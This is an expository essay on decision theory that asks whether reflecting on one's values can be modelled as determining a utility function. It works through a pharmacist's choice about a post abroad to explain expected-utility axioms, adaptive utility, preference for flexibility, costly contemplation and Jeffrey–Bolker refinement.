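# Can Reflection on One's Values Be Modelled as Determining a Utility Function?

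## What a utility function is, and what it would mean for reflection to determine one

Reflection on one's values means clarifying and questioning what one cares about before acting. It differs from gathering facts, since a person may know all the relevant facts about two jobs and still not know which she wants, because she has not worked out how much the things at stake matter to her. According to expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty in economics and much of philosophy, a rational agent's preferences fit a utility function. This function assigns numbers to outcomes so that she prefers the option with the higher average number, with each outcome weighted by its probability. To ask whether one can model reflection as determining a utility function is to ask whether this theory can accommodate reflection, and whether a person who has finished reflecting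 has a set of such numbers.

Some decision theorists treat reflection as a kind of learning, in which a person finds out what she already wants. Others treat it as refining options she had described too coarsely, or as forming new preferences. Critics of these models hold that reflection may leave values unranked, or that values guide action differently from utilities. One school of psychotherapy treats values as directions of living that a person chooses. The disagreement is partly about reflection itself and partly the result of writers using "utility" and "determine" in different senses.

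Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, has been offered a three-year post abroad. The work is more interesting than her current job, and she has long thought of herself as someone who would one day live in another country. Her father is eighty and lives twenty minutes from her. She has read the contract and visited the city, and she has no more facts to collect. She now asks herself how much the work matters to her, what she owes her father, and whether the wish to live abroad is still hers or is left over from ten years ago. These are questions about her values. A person's values are the things they consider worth caring about and relevant to how to act. Ruth can value her father's company without ranking it against anything else, which is one reason to distinguish valuing from preferring.

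### Measuring a utility

Decision theory starts from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes preferring one option to another as taking it to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Suppose Ruth ranks three outcomes, from best to worst. In the first, she takes the post and it goes well. In the second, she stays where she is. In the third, she takes the post, it goes badly, and she comes home after a year to find her old job gone. Any three descending numbers can represent this order, such as 2, 1 and 0, or 1.2, 1 and 0.

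Numbers of this kind can't guide choices that involve risk. If Ruth thinks the post has a 0.7 chance of going well, then with the numbers 2, 1 and 0 it averages 1.4, which is better than staying at 1. With 1.2, 1 and 0 it averages 0.84, which is worse. Both sets of numbers record her ranking correctly, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one outcome to another.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, measured these distances with lotteries, as Frank Ramsey had suggested in 1926. *Utilities*, a chapter of an open textbook, contains a step-by-step version. We offer Ruth an imaginary lottery between her best outcome and her worst, at even odds, and ask whether she would rather have the lottery or stay for certain. We raise the chance of the best outcome if she would rather stay, lower it if she would rather have the lottery, and repeat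 until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of the best outcome is 3/4, and we assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then staying has a utility of 3/4, the expected utility of the lottery she finds equally good (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). The real post, at a 0.7 chance of success, has an expected utility of 0.7, so she prefers to stay. If she had put the chance at 0.8, she would have preferred to go.

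The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we assign 1 to the bad outcome and 5 to the good one, staying gets 4 and the post gets 3.8, so staying still ranks higher. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 4, plus 1. "Unique up to scale and zero point" means that if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. On every such scale, staying lies three quarters of the way from Ruth's worst outcome to her best.

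So staying has no absolute utility, and Ruth's 3/4 can't be compared with her sister's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can have identical preferences over every lottery even if one of them finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it only the least bad. The same problem arises within one life. If Ruth has one utility function before reflecting and another afterwards, the measurement doesn't put the two on a common scale, so a model that averages over the functions she might end up with needs some other basis for that scale.

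The lottery procedure takes for granted that Ruth evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on her preferences:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
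- *Continuity*: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- *Independence*: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does so when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third outcome.

Their theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, including lotteries with other lotteries as prizes. An agent's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u*, unique up to scale and zero point, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, that quantity is EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

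Every one of the axioms is open to dispute. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C pays to swap C for A, trades her way back to C, and then pays again. Many people reject continuity by saying they would accept no risk of death, however small, for ten dollars, though they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note. Completeness is the axiom most obviously relevant to Ruth, since she may find that she prefers neither the post nor staying, and that she doesn't consider them equally good either.

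### What the numbers stand for

Suppose Ruth declines, and her sister asks why. On one reading of the theory, Ruth can say only that she preferred to stay. She has her utilities because she has her preferences, so she cannot use the figure of 3/4 to justify her preference. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, calls this the preference-first conception. On the other reading, the number measures how much Ruth values staying compared with the alternatives. That is a fact about her mind, which the lottery questions help to uncover, and she can cite it in her answer. Pettigrew calls this the deliberative conception, and observes in its favour that people who have to defend their preferences do offer reasons. Other writers call roughly the same two views *formalism* and *realism*.

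The division is less clean than the two names suggest. Buchak's *Decision Theory* separates whether preferences define utility or only provide evidence of it from whether utility corresponds to anything psychologically real, such as strength of desire. Functionalists hold that utility is real and that its role in preference at least partly constitutes it. For Ruth's purposes they belong with the realists, since on their view the number describes something in her.

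What the theory requires of Ruth depends on which reading one adopts. "Maximise expected utility" can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", or it can mean "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". Buchak shows that only the second is equivalent to obeying the axioms. Ruth can satisfy it by going abroad with one coherent set of preferences or by staying at home with another, but a person who is reflecting wants to know which set to have. A formalist can tell her if her preferences conflict, but has no further advice if they don't.

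According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically take the realist view and economists the formalist one. He concludes that realism is better for describing how people choose, but that a theory of how they ought to choose needs the formalist reading. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, goes further and argues that even those who want to explain choices in everyday terms should treat preferences as redescriptions of choice behaviour, because the preferences in decision theory have very specific objects. We ordinarily explain why someone drank from a mug by saying that she wanted coffee, but the corresponding preference is for coffee in the morning, on a day when she is not running late, with enough left for her flatmate. Thoma doubts that people generally have attitudes to anything so specific. Similarly,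 Ruth cares about her father but may have no attitude at all to three years abroad with a telephone call every Sunday and two visits a year.

The psychologist Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, takes nearly the opposite position. He defines utility as the degree to which an outcome achieves a person's goals or values, which are the standards she uses to judge outcomes. He thinks it is best measured by asking her to judge outcomes, not by watching her choose. If her choices conflict with her goals, that is some evidence that the choices are mistaken. This account is much closer to what Ruth thinks she is doing when she checks her inclination to stay against what matters to her, but it assumes that she already has standards to consult.

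A middle course would be to count a preference as real only if the person both states it and acts on it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects to this in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, as Buchak (2009) explains in a review of the book. Suppose Ruth says she prefers the post but week after week fails to sign the contract. She has to decide whether to endorse what she says or what she does. To decide that, she needs a considered preference about which to endorse, and so on without end. The theorem does not help her, because it starts from preferences she has already settled.

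### Discovering, completing, choosing

"Determine" can mean "find out", as when a surveyor determines the height of a hill. In this sense, reflection determines Ruth's utility function if the function exists beforehand and she comes to know it by reflecting. She can then be wrong about it, and more reflection can correct her. This idea fits naturally with realism, since for a formalist the only thing she could be wrong about is her own preferences.

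Reflection might instead *complete* a function that was only partly fixed. Suppose that before she reflects, Ruth can say only that she prefers staying to the lottery at a 0.6 chance of success, and prefers the lottery to staying at a 0.9 chance. The utility of staying then lies somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and each number in that range gives a utility function that fits all her preferences. At a 0.7 chance of success, some of these functions favour the lottery and others favour staying. Reflection narrows the range, perhaps to a single number.

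Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* argues that, on the formalist reading, everyone is in this position to some degree. The theorem needs a complete ranking of infinitely many lotteries, but a human mind can hold only finitely many preferences. Many theorists have therefore weakened completeness to require only that an agent *could* fill the gaps without breaking the other axioms. There are usually infinitely many ways to do so, each with its own utility function, and the whole set of these functions then represents the agent. Under the rule of choice that Wedgwood describes for such agents, an option is rational if at least one function in the set ranks it highest, so Ruth may go or stay.

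Finally, "determine" can mean to settle by decision, as when a committee determines next year's budget. In this sense, Ruth chooses a utility function or the preferences that give rise to one. Nothing about her beforehand made 0.65 or 0.8 the correct figure for staying, and she makes one of them hers by adopting it. An outsider who saw only that the range had narrowed to 0.8 could not tell whether Ruth had discovered that figure or chosen it.

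### Fit, the decision to reflect, and guidance

The claim that expected-utility theory can model reflection is also ambiguous, whichever sense of "determine" is meant. It may mean that the preferences Ruth has after reflecting fit a utility function. It may mean that she maximised expected utility in deciding to reflect, instead of signing or refusing on the day the letter came, by weighing what she might gain from a better choice against the contemplation cost (the time, effort and discomfort of thinking about her father's old age). Or it may mean that a utility function plays the same role in her deliberation as her values do, giving her something to consult and a reason to act.

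Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Ruth's final preferences might satisfy every axiom even though she never weighed the downsides of reflecting and never thought about anything like a utility. Buchak's review gives a more general reason to keep such claims separate. Decision theory is used to guide an agent's choices, to assess them, and to explain or predict them. Buchak doubts Bermúdez's claim that a version of the theory fit for one of these uses must be fit for the others.

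### Why some utility function nearly always fits

The claim about fit is the easiest of these to establish, and therefore the least informative. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains why with an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. His preferences are circular, so no utility function fits them. The usual remedy is to divide "home" into two outcomes, home with cowardice and home without it. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, so his preferences are no longer circular.

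The trouble with this remedy is that it works for everybody. Filipović invents an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about particular pairings. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative was Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative was Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become as transitive as Maurice's. More generally, we can describe each outcome so fully that the description includes what the agent turned down and when, then assign 1 to every outcome she chose and 0 to every outcome she rejected, so that she maximises utility whatever she does.

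Redescribing outcomes can also remove violations of independence in preferences about risk. In a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which, of a hundred tickets, 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. This pattern violates independence, because the second pair of options is the first pair with the $2,400 prize on 66 tickets removed from both sides. But if the outcome of the losing ticket in the first lottery is described as "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain", it is different from and worse than plain nothing, and the violation disappears.

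A utility function fitted this way is not unique. In the recipe above, 10 and −3 would work as well as 1 and 0, and so would a different pair of numbers for every choice, because no outcome appears in more than one choice to link the numbers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem avoids this by requiring preferences over all lotteries among the outcomes, but when outcomes are described very finely, many of those lotteries are hard to understand. For example, "home, having refused the mountains" is a strange prize in a lottery where nobody offered the mountains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to Leonard Savage's version of the theory, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as her utilities from her preferences. So finer descriptions make it easier to fit a utility function to what Ruth does, but the fit then does less to determine which function is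 hers.

Some philosophers accept this and regard the theory as a way of organising a description of people's beliefs and desires, rather than a standard they could fail to meet. Others limit how outcomes may be described. Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On his view, cowardice counts as such a difference because it makes staying at home worse. Filipović replies with a harder case, in which Maurice would merely feel silly if he refused the mountains and then watched a documentary about them. We must know whether the silliness changes the value of the outcome to know whether it counts, but we can't know that without already knowing whether Maurice may rationally treat the two outcomes as different.

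Whether or not Broome can escape that circle, his restriction means that someone has to decide whether "staying" and "staying out of fear" are two outcomes or one, and whether three years abroad with Ruth's father in good health is the same outcome as three years abroad while he declines. The axioms don't answer these questions. They are among the things Ruth is trying to work out when she reflects, and until she has, there is no fixed list of outcomes for a utility function to assign numbers to.

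## Reflection as learning what one already wants

Suppose Ruth has a utility function but doesn't know what it is. Reflection is then a way to find out, and decision theory already has an account of inquiry. A person who is unsure about the world assigns probabilities to the ways it might be and revises them as evidence comes in. She keeps looking for evidence as long as the likely improvement in her choice is worth the effort and expense. Several economists and statisticians have applied this account to taste uncertainty, which is an agent's uncertainty about which utility function is hers.

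### Adaptive utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed the idea in the 1970s. In *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) observe that standard decision theory lets new information change a person's probabilities but not her utilities. They therefore make utility depend on an unknown parameter, θ. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential decision making with adaptive utility*, calls θ the person's "state of mind" and writes *u(r | θ)* for the utility of outcome *r* if θ is her true state of mind. She assigns a probability to each possible value of θ, and the adaptive utility of *r* is the average of *u(r | θ)* weighted by those probabilities. When she learns something that bears on θ, she revises the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, and her adaptive utilities change with them.

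We can apply this to Ruth by assuming that she is unsure only how much she would value the life the post offers, not whether the post will go well. Staying is worth 50 to her. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance that she would thrive abroad, making the post worth 80, and a 0.6 chance that she would miss home too much, making it worth 20. The post's adaptive utility is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. If she has to decide on the spot, she should stay, just as she should if she were certain that the post was worth 44. Houlding points out that this holds for any single decision. Taste uncertainty makes a difference only when the person can learn something before a later choice.

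Averaging over states of mind brings back the problem of scale. Suppose we halve all the distances between utilities in the state of mind in which Ruth would miss home. Her preferences there don't change, but the post rises from 20 to 35 while staying remains at 50. The post now averages 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 35 = 53, so she should go. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier, who studied the same kind of averaging, noticed this sensitivity. As Houlding explains, he dealt with it by assuming that the best and worst outcomes are the same in every state of mind, and by giving each a utility that doesn't vary between states.

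Houlding finds that assumption too strong because it doesn't allow for a person whose preferences might turn out to be reversed. He instead asks the person to compare combinations of an outcome and a state of mind. Ruth would have to say whether going abroad as someone who thrives there is better than staying as someone who would have been miserable abroad, and by how much. Nobody can offer her that choice, because she can't pick her state of mind, and Houlding admits that such comparisons are far from trivial. The figures 80, 50 and 20 depend on her having made these comparisons.

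### Preference for flexibility

To find out whether Ruth is unsure of her tastes, an outsider can look at how she treats her options before she has to choose. Suppose the hospital abroad will hold the post for her if she pays a fee. If she knew she preferred staying, she would gain nothing by paying. But if she expects to know her preferences better next month, she may be glad to pay.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices of this kind. In his model, a person chooses between menus, which are sets of options from which she will later pick one. He assumed that she finds a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and he allowed her to prefer two menus combined to either of them alone. He proved that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. If Ruth expects to learn her tastes for certain without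 giving anything up, the menu containing only "stay" is worth 50 to her and the menu containing only "go" is worth 44. The menu with both is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62, because she will go if she turns out to be someone who would thrive and stay otherwise. She should therefore be willing to give up as much as 12 to keep the post open.

In this calculation, Ruth learns her tastes by next month without any effort. But reflection takes work, and she can decide how much of it to do.

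### Costly contemplation

Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, built a model in which learning about one's own tastes takes effort. In their opening example, a coin toss will decide whether a diner goes to a restaurant that serves tuna and salmon or one that serves filet mignon and ribeye. She can choose a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait and choose one dish afterwards. If working out what she feels like eating takes effort, she will prefer to wait, because choosing beforehand means thinking about two menus when only one will matter. Ergin and Sarver call this preference *aversion to contingent planning*.

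They state this as an axiom by treating a plan made before the toss as a lottery. The plan "salmon if heads, filet if tails" gives an even chance of either dish. If A and B are menus, the set of all plans that pick one option from each is a mixture of the two, written αA + (1 − α)B, where α is the probability that A is the menu that counts. According to the axiom, if the person finds A at least as good as B, she also finds A at least as good as αA + (1 − α)B.

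Their other distinctive axiom is *independence of degenerate decisions*. Suppose Ruth chooses from a menu A, but her choice takes effect only with probability α, and otherwise she gets a fixed option *p*. The smaller α is, the less reason she has to think hard. But swapping *p* for another fixed option *q* gives her no reason to think more or less, since she has no say over the fallback. So if she prefers menu A to menu B when *p* is the fallback, she should still prefer it when *q* is, provided α stays the same. The axiom allows contemplation to inform her about her tastes, but not simply to make her more optimistic about how much she will enjoy a given option.

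Ergin and Sarver add three more familiar conditions. Her ranking of menus is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and adding options never makes a menu worse. They prove that a person's preferences over menus satisfy all five conditions if and only if she ranks menus by the following quantity:

V(A) = max over G in 𝒢 of { E[ max over p in A of E[U | G]·p ] − c(G) }

The symbols have these meanings:

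- A is a menu, and *p* is an option on it. Each option is a lottery, which is a list of probabilities, one for each outcome.
- U is a list of the person's utilities, one for each outcome. It depends on a state that she doesn't know, which plays the same part as Houlding's state of mind.
- G is a contemplation strategy, a way of thinking the matter over. Formally it is a division of the possible states into groups, such that after thinking she knows which group the true state is in but can't tell apart the states within it. 𝒢 is the collection of strategies open to her.
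- E[U | G] is her estimate of her utilities after she has followed G, averaged over the states she still can't tell apart.
- E[U | G]·*p* is the expected utility of *p* on that estimate.
- The inner "max" is her choice of the best option on the menu, given what she has learned. The outer E averages over the things she might learn.
- c(G) is the contemplation cost of G, in units of utility. The outer "max" is her choice of the strategy that leaves her with most once she has paid for it.

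Ergin and Sarver also give a variant for people whose only constraint is time, which drops the subtraction and allows any strategy whose cost is below a fixed limit. This variant would fit Ruth's case if thinking didn't distress her but the hospital wanted an answer by Friday.

### How much reflection is worth to Ruth

Ruth's simplest strategy is not to reflect, in which case she stays and her expected utility is 50. Complete reflection would tell her for certain which kind of person she is, which, as we found earlier, raises her expected utility to 62.

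Now suppose that a week of thinking, with some long talks with her sister, would give her a verdict that is right 75 per cent of the time, whichever way the truth lies. Four things could happen:

| Ruth's actual taste | Her verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| She would thrive abroad | Go | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
| She would thrive abroad | Stay | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| She would miss home | Go | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
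| She would miss home | Stay | 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 |

The strategy divides these four states into two groups, because she learns her verdict but not whether it is right. She reaches the verdict "go" with probability 0.45, and it is correct in two cases out of three. The post is then worth ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 20 = 60, so she goes. After the verdict "stay", which has probability 0.55, the post is worth about 31, so she stays and gets 50. Her expected utility is 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 50 = 54.5.

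The week is therefore worth 4.5 to her and complete reflection 12, before subtracting the disutility of reflecting. If the week has a disutility of 2, she is left with 52.5. If complete reflection would mean months of going over her childhood and imagining her father's death, with a disutility of 10, she is left with 52. She does best to stop after a week, although a verdict to go would still have a one in three chance of being wrong. If the disutility of complete reflection were less than 9.5, she ought to carry on.

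The same figures explain aversion to contingent planning. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ruth is offered this post or a different one, about which she is equally unsure, and that thinking about one teaches her nothing about the other. If she waits for the toss, she spends a week thinking about the offer she gets, and her position is worth 52.5. If she must commit to a decision on both posts before the toss, a week spent on either has only half its usual benefit, 2.25, because there is an even chance that she won't be offered that post. Each week still subtracts 2, so two weeks of thought bring her to 50 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 50.5.

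Reflection has value in this model only if it might change what Ruth does. If she had begun with a 0.1 chance that she would thrive abroad, a favourable verdict after a week would raise that chance only to a quarter, and the post would be worth 35. She would stay whatever the verdict, so reflecting for a week would be worth nothing and she shouldn't do it. Many people would still want to know what they wanted, even just to stop wondering or to explain themselves to others. Ergin and Sarver also leave out regret, which might make Ruth wish that the letter had never come. They note that regret could lead someone to prefer a smaller menu, which their axioms rule out. They also assume that she picks the best contemplation strategy, although choosing one may itself take thought.

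### Why reflection can't be expected to favour one side

In Ruth's example, the post is worth either 60 or about 31 to her after a week's thought. Weighted by their probabilities, these values average 44, which is what the post was worth to her before she began. The same holds for complete reflection, after which the post is worth 80 or 20. Ergin and Sarver require this of every contemplation strategy in their model. Contemplation may change a person's tastes greatly, but it must not shift them on average. This is a form of the reflection principle, which requires one's present valuation of an option to equal the valuation one expects to have after reflection.

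If reflection is learning, the condition is hard to dispute. Suppose Ruth says that the post is worth 44 to her but is sure that a week's thought would bring her round to about 55. If she regards the week's thought as a better guide than her present impression, she already has reason to think the post is worth about 55 and should say so now. If instead she expects it only to sway her as an advertisement would, she isn't expecting to learn. People sometimes foresee where reflection will take them. Someone may know that whenever she thinks about her father for long enough, she decides to stay. On the learning view, she should either decide to stay now or treat those long thoughts as biased evidence.

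### What an observer could find out

Ruth's choices among menus do not reveal the set of tastes she thinks she might later have, because different sets in Kreps's representation can fit the same choices. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that the set is essentially unique if the menus contain lotteries. An observer could then learn from Ruth's choices that she thinks she might later prefer going and might later prefer staying.

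Ruth's choices among menus don't reveal how likely she thinks each possible taste is. *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* (Sadowski 2009) gives the algebra. Each taste enters a menu's value as a probability multiplied by a utility, so we can raise the probability and shrink the utilities in proportion without changing that value. Suppose Ruth has an even chance of thriving abroad, with staying worth 40 and the post worth 64 if she would, and staying worth 60 and the post worth 24 if she wouldn't. Staying still averages 50, the post still averages 44, and the menu containing both is still worth 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 60 = 62. We therefore can't tell from her choices among menus whether the probability is 0.4 or 0.5.

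Costly contemplation makes matters worse, as Ergin and Sarver show with an example of three outcomes and three equally likely states. In one description of a person, each state gives a different outcome a utility of 2 and the other two −1. In another, each state gives a different outcome −2 and the other two 1. By contemplating, she can find out only whether one particular state holds. Under the first description, she then has a one-third chance of having the utilities (2, −1, −1) and a two-thirds chance of (−1, ½, ½). Under the second, she has a one-third chance of (−2, 1, 1) and a two-thirds chance of (1, −½, −½). Multiplying each list by its probability gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓) and (−⅔, ⅓, ⅓) under both descriptions. Each menu therefore has the same value to her under both, although she is looking for a favourite under the first and for something to avoid under the second.

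Ergin and Sarver prove that these products of probability and utility, together with the costs of the strategies, are unique up to scale and zero point. An observer can therefore compare how costly two people find contemplation, if they agree about fixed options. Ruth would accept a fixed option worth 53 in place of the choice between staying and going, while someone with the same tastes who could reflect at no cost would require one worth 62. But strategies that a person would never use do not affect her choices. Someone who has only one way of thinking things over, however poor, can make exactly the same choices as someone who learns everything about her tastes at no cost.

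Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine people's choices of menus with how often they later pick each option. Suppose someone insists on a restaurant that serves both steak and salad but always orders steak. Her belief that she might want salad was probably mistaken. Ahn and Sarver show that a person has foreseen her own tastes correctly if she sometimes picks any option whose addition makes a menu better in her eyes, and if any added option she sometimes picks for reasons other than breaking a tie also made the menu better in her eyes. The combined data then determine the probabilities of her tastes and the relative sizes of her utilities. This solves Sadowski's problem when someone chooses repeatedly, but Ruth will answer the letter only once, so there are no frequencies to observe.

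### Learning by trying

Some tastes are easier to discover by experience than by thought. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe a consumer who tries different goods partly to learn what she prefers. They treat this as an investment in information, and expect that her uncertainty will usually decrease as she invests more money, time or effort.

Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models how such an investment looks to an observer. Alice knows how she feels about the bus but has never used Uber, which is new to her city. She expects to walk to work from tomorrow, so she takes the bus this morning. During the day she learns that she will be commuting for a few more weeks, and she goes home by Uber. She seems to have reversed her preference, but she thought all along that the bus was probably better. She tried Uber because she now had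 more journeys on which to use what she learned. In Cooke's model, a person who consumes something learns exactly how much utility it gives her, and rules out every utility function that assigns it a different value. She may also learn about things she hasn't tried. If Alice expects to feel much the same about all ride services, she can learn something about Uber from a trip with a competitor.

For Ruth, the equivalent would be a trial period abroad. Let δ be the weight of the time after the trial relative to the trial. If she stays at home, she learns nothing and gets 50 during the trial and 50δ afterwards. If she goes, she gets 44 on average during the trial, and then chooses knowing her tastes, which is worth 62δ. Going is better if 12δ is more than 6, so she should try the post if δ is more than 1/2, even though she expects to enjoy the trial less than staying at home.

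There is some evidence that people experiment in this way. Houlding describes a study by Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane of detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers sometimes buy an unfamiliar brand to learn about it fitted the data slightly better than a model in which they always buy the brand that seems best at the time. But the shoppers were unsure how well a detergent cleans or protects colours, which is a fact about the detergent. The result shows that people may choose something to gain information, but it is weak evidence that they are learning about their tastes. Ruth also can't answer many of her questions by experiment, since she can't spend her father's last years away from him to see whether she minds and then spend them again at home.

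The two kinds of learning are often hard to separate. Ruth might ask her father's doctor about his health while also asking herself how much she would mind being away if he became ill. In *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs*, Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski (2020) model a person who chooses how to learn about the world and her tastes together. They also consider people for whom the choice of information changes the value of the outcome, such as someone who enjoys a success more if she chose well than if she was lucky. For such a person, learning about the world does not simply reveal tastes she already had.

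### Beliefs about one's own values

These representation theorems concern people who choose *as if* they were uncertain about their tastes. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the uncertainty is real. People say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they pursued for years now looks to them like a social script. They are correcting their beliefs about their values. Someone whose urges had merely changed since last year would have no reason to say that she had been wrong.

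If people have beliefs about their values, they must get evidence about them from somewhere, but facts about how the world is don't seem to settle how it should be. In the online essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell restate their answer that the brain treats its own reward signals as the evidence. Enjoying a thing counts in favour of the belief that one values it, and disgust counts against it. Neither is conclusive, because a feeling can have other causes. In their example, a man enjoys a Mexican dish, feels disgusted when he hears that it consists of ant larvae, and then partly discounts the disgust because he knows that he recoils from eating any insect. Similarly, if Ruth feels dread whenever she picks up the contract, but has felt dread before signing every contract in her life, she learns little about the post from the feeling.

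This describes much ordinary reflection well, and it explains why reflecting involves more than consulting one's feelings. But evidence has to be evidence of something. Wentworth and Lorell say that values are "fictional" in the sense that Harry Potter is: they are not physical things, but one can still learn about them through reward signals, which act as a kind of screen. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because readers can't change what happens in a novel by thinking about it, whereas Ruth's feelings about living abroad depend partly on what she has been thinking. Many questions about a novel's hero also have no answer.

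### Whether there is a fact to learn

Houlding openly states the premise of the learning view, which is that a person's true preferences are fixed in advance, she isn't free to choose them, and only her beliefs about them change. He defends the idea of uncertain preferences by pointing out that people test-drive cars, that shops give away free samples, and that people are sometimes disappointed even when they get exactly what they expected. The first two examples show less than he suggests, because a test drive or a sample also provides facts about the product. Disappointment is better evidence, if the person knew all the facts. Even then, she may have lost a taste she used to have.

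Houlding makes a similar complaint about Cyert and DeGroot. They suggested that fashions come and go because consumers revise their beliefs about what they like, but he thinks it more likely that the consumers' actual utilities change. In another of their examples, someone selling a house no longer wants to sell at her asking price once a buyer has offered it. Houlding doubts that this is learning, since she seems to learn nothing about her tastes from the offer.

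Preference for flexibility doesn't settle whether Ruth is discovering her tastes or changing them, either. She would pay to keep the post open if she expected to discover a fixed taste next month, but also if she expected her tastes to drift or to depend on her mood that morning. The frequencies that Ahn and Sarver use are equally compatible with all three. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes testing whether one set of values or two gives the simpler account of a person's reward signals over time. If Ruth longed to live abroad at thirty and feels nothing about it at forty, it may be simpler to say that her values changed than that she was mistaken for years. The test can distinguish a change from a discovery in clear cases, but it needs a long record, and Ruth can't use it to predict which she will undergo.

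The premise need not be as strong as Houlding makes it. Ruth's tastes can change over the decades as long as they stay the same while she investigates them and for the three years of the post. But the learning view must assume that reflecting doesn't change them. Her 75 per cent was the chance that her verdict would match a taste she already had. If the week's thought creates the taste, the verdict has no earlier taste to match, and the gain from 50 to 54.5 is no longer the value of information. She might do better still by learning to love staying at home. There is psychological evidence that people construct some preferences when asked about them, and the calculation doesn't apply to those preferences.

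For other preferences, the assumption is reasonable. Ruth probably has a settled disposition to enjoy or dislike living among strangers, and she can be wrong about it. If she has one, reflecting at different times and from different starting points should lead her to roughly the same answer, and the differences should shrink as she continues. It is less clear that she already has a settled answer to how much of her career she owes her father.

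The model also requires her to list her possible tastes and give each a probability before she starts. Halfway through the week, she may realise that she minds less about being far from her father than about leaving her sister to look after him alone. If that possibility wasn't on her list, she can't add it by revising the probabilities of those that were.

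## Reflection as refining one's options and what one values in them

When Ruth realises that she minds most about leaving her sister to look after their father alone, she is dividing an option rather than finding out which of the tastes on her list is really hers. "Taking the post" now covers both taking it and leaving her sister to cope, and taking it and paying someone to help, and she can value the two differently. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model reflection using divisions like this one, which they call refinement. They prove that an agent can expect to do better by refining the option she currently likes best than by taking it as it is.

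### Acts, states and outcomes as propositions

In Savage's version of decision theory, acts, states of the world and outcomes are different kinds of thing, and the theorist fixes the list of each before the agent chooses. London and Mohseni instead use a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s, in which all three are propositions, or things that can be true or false. "Ruth stays", "Ruth's father falls ill" and "Ruth stays and her father falls ill" are all propositions, and Ruth can give each a probability and a utility. An act is a proposition that she can make true.

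The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. If B₁ and B₂ are the two ways in which A could be true, then:

U(A) = P(B₁ | A)·U(A and B₁) + P(B₂ | A)·U(A and B₂)

This formula goes with an axiom called *averaging*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, under this axiom, no proposition can be better or worse than all the ways it could be true. The framework also assumes that one can always divide a proposition further, if only by adding how a coin would land. A finer description of staying is therefore another proposition that the theory already includes.

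Bolker proved that preferences satisfying his axioms fit some probability function together with some utility function, but a drawback of the framework is that this pair isn't unique. The same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely, and can fit utility functions that differ in more than their scale and zero point. Someone who knew all of Ruth's preferences might therefore be unable to tell which utility function was hers. The philosopher James Joyce restores uniqueness by adding conditions on which propositions she considers more likely than others.

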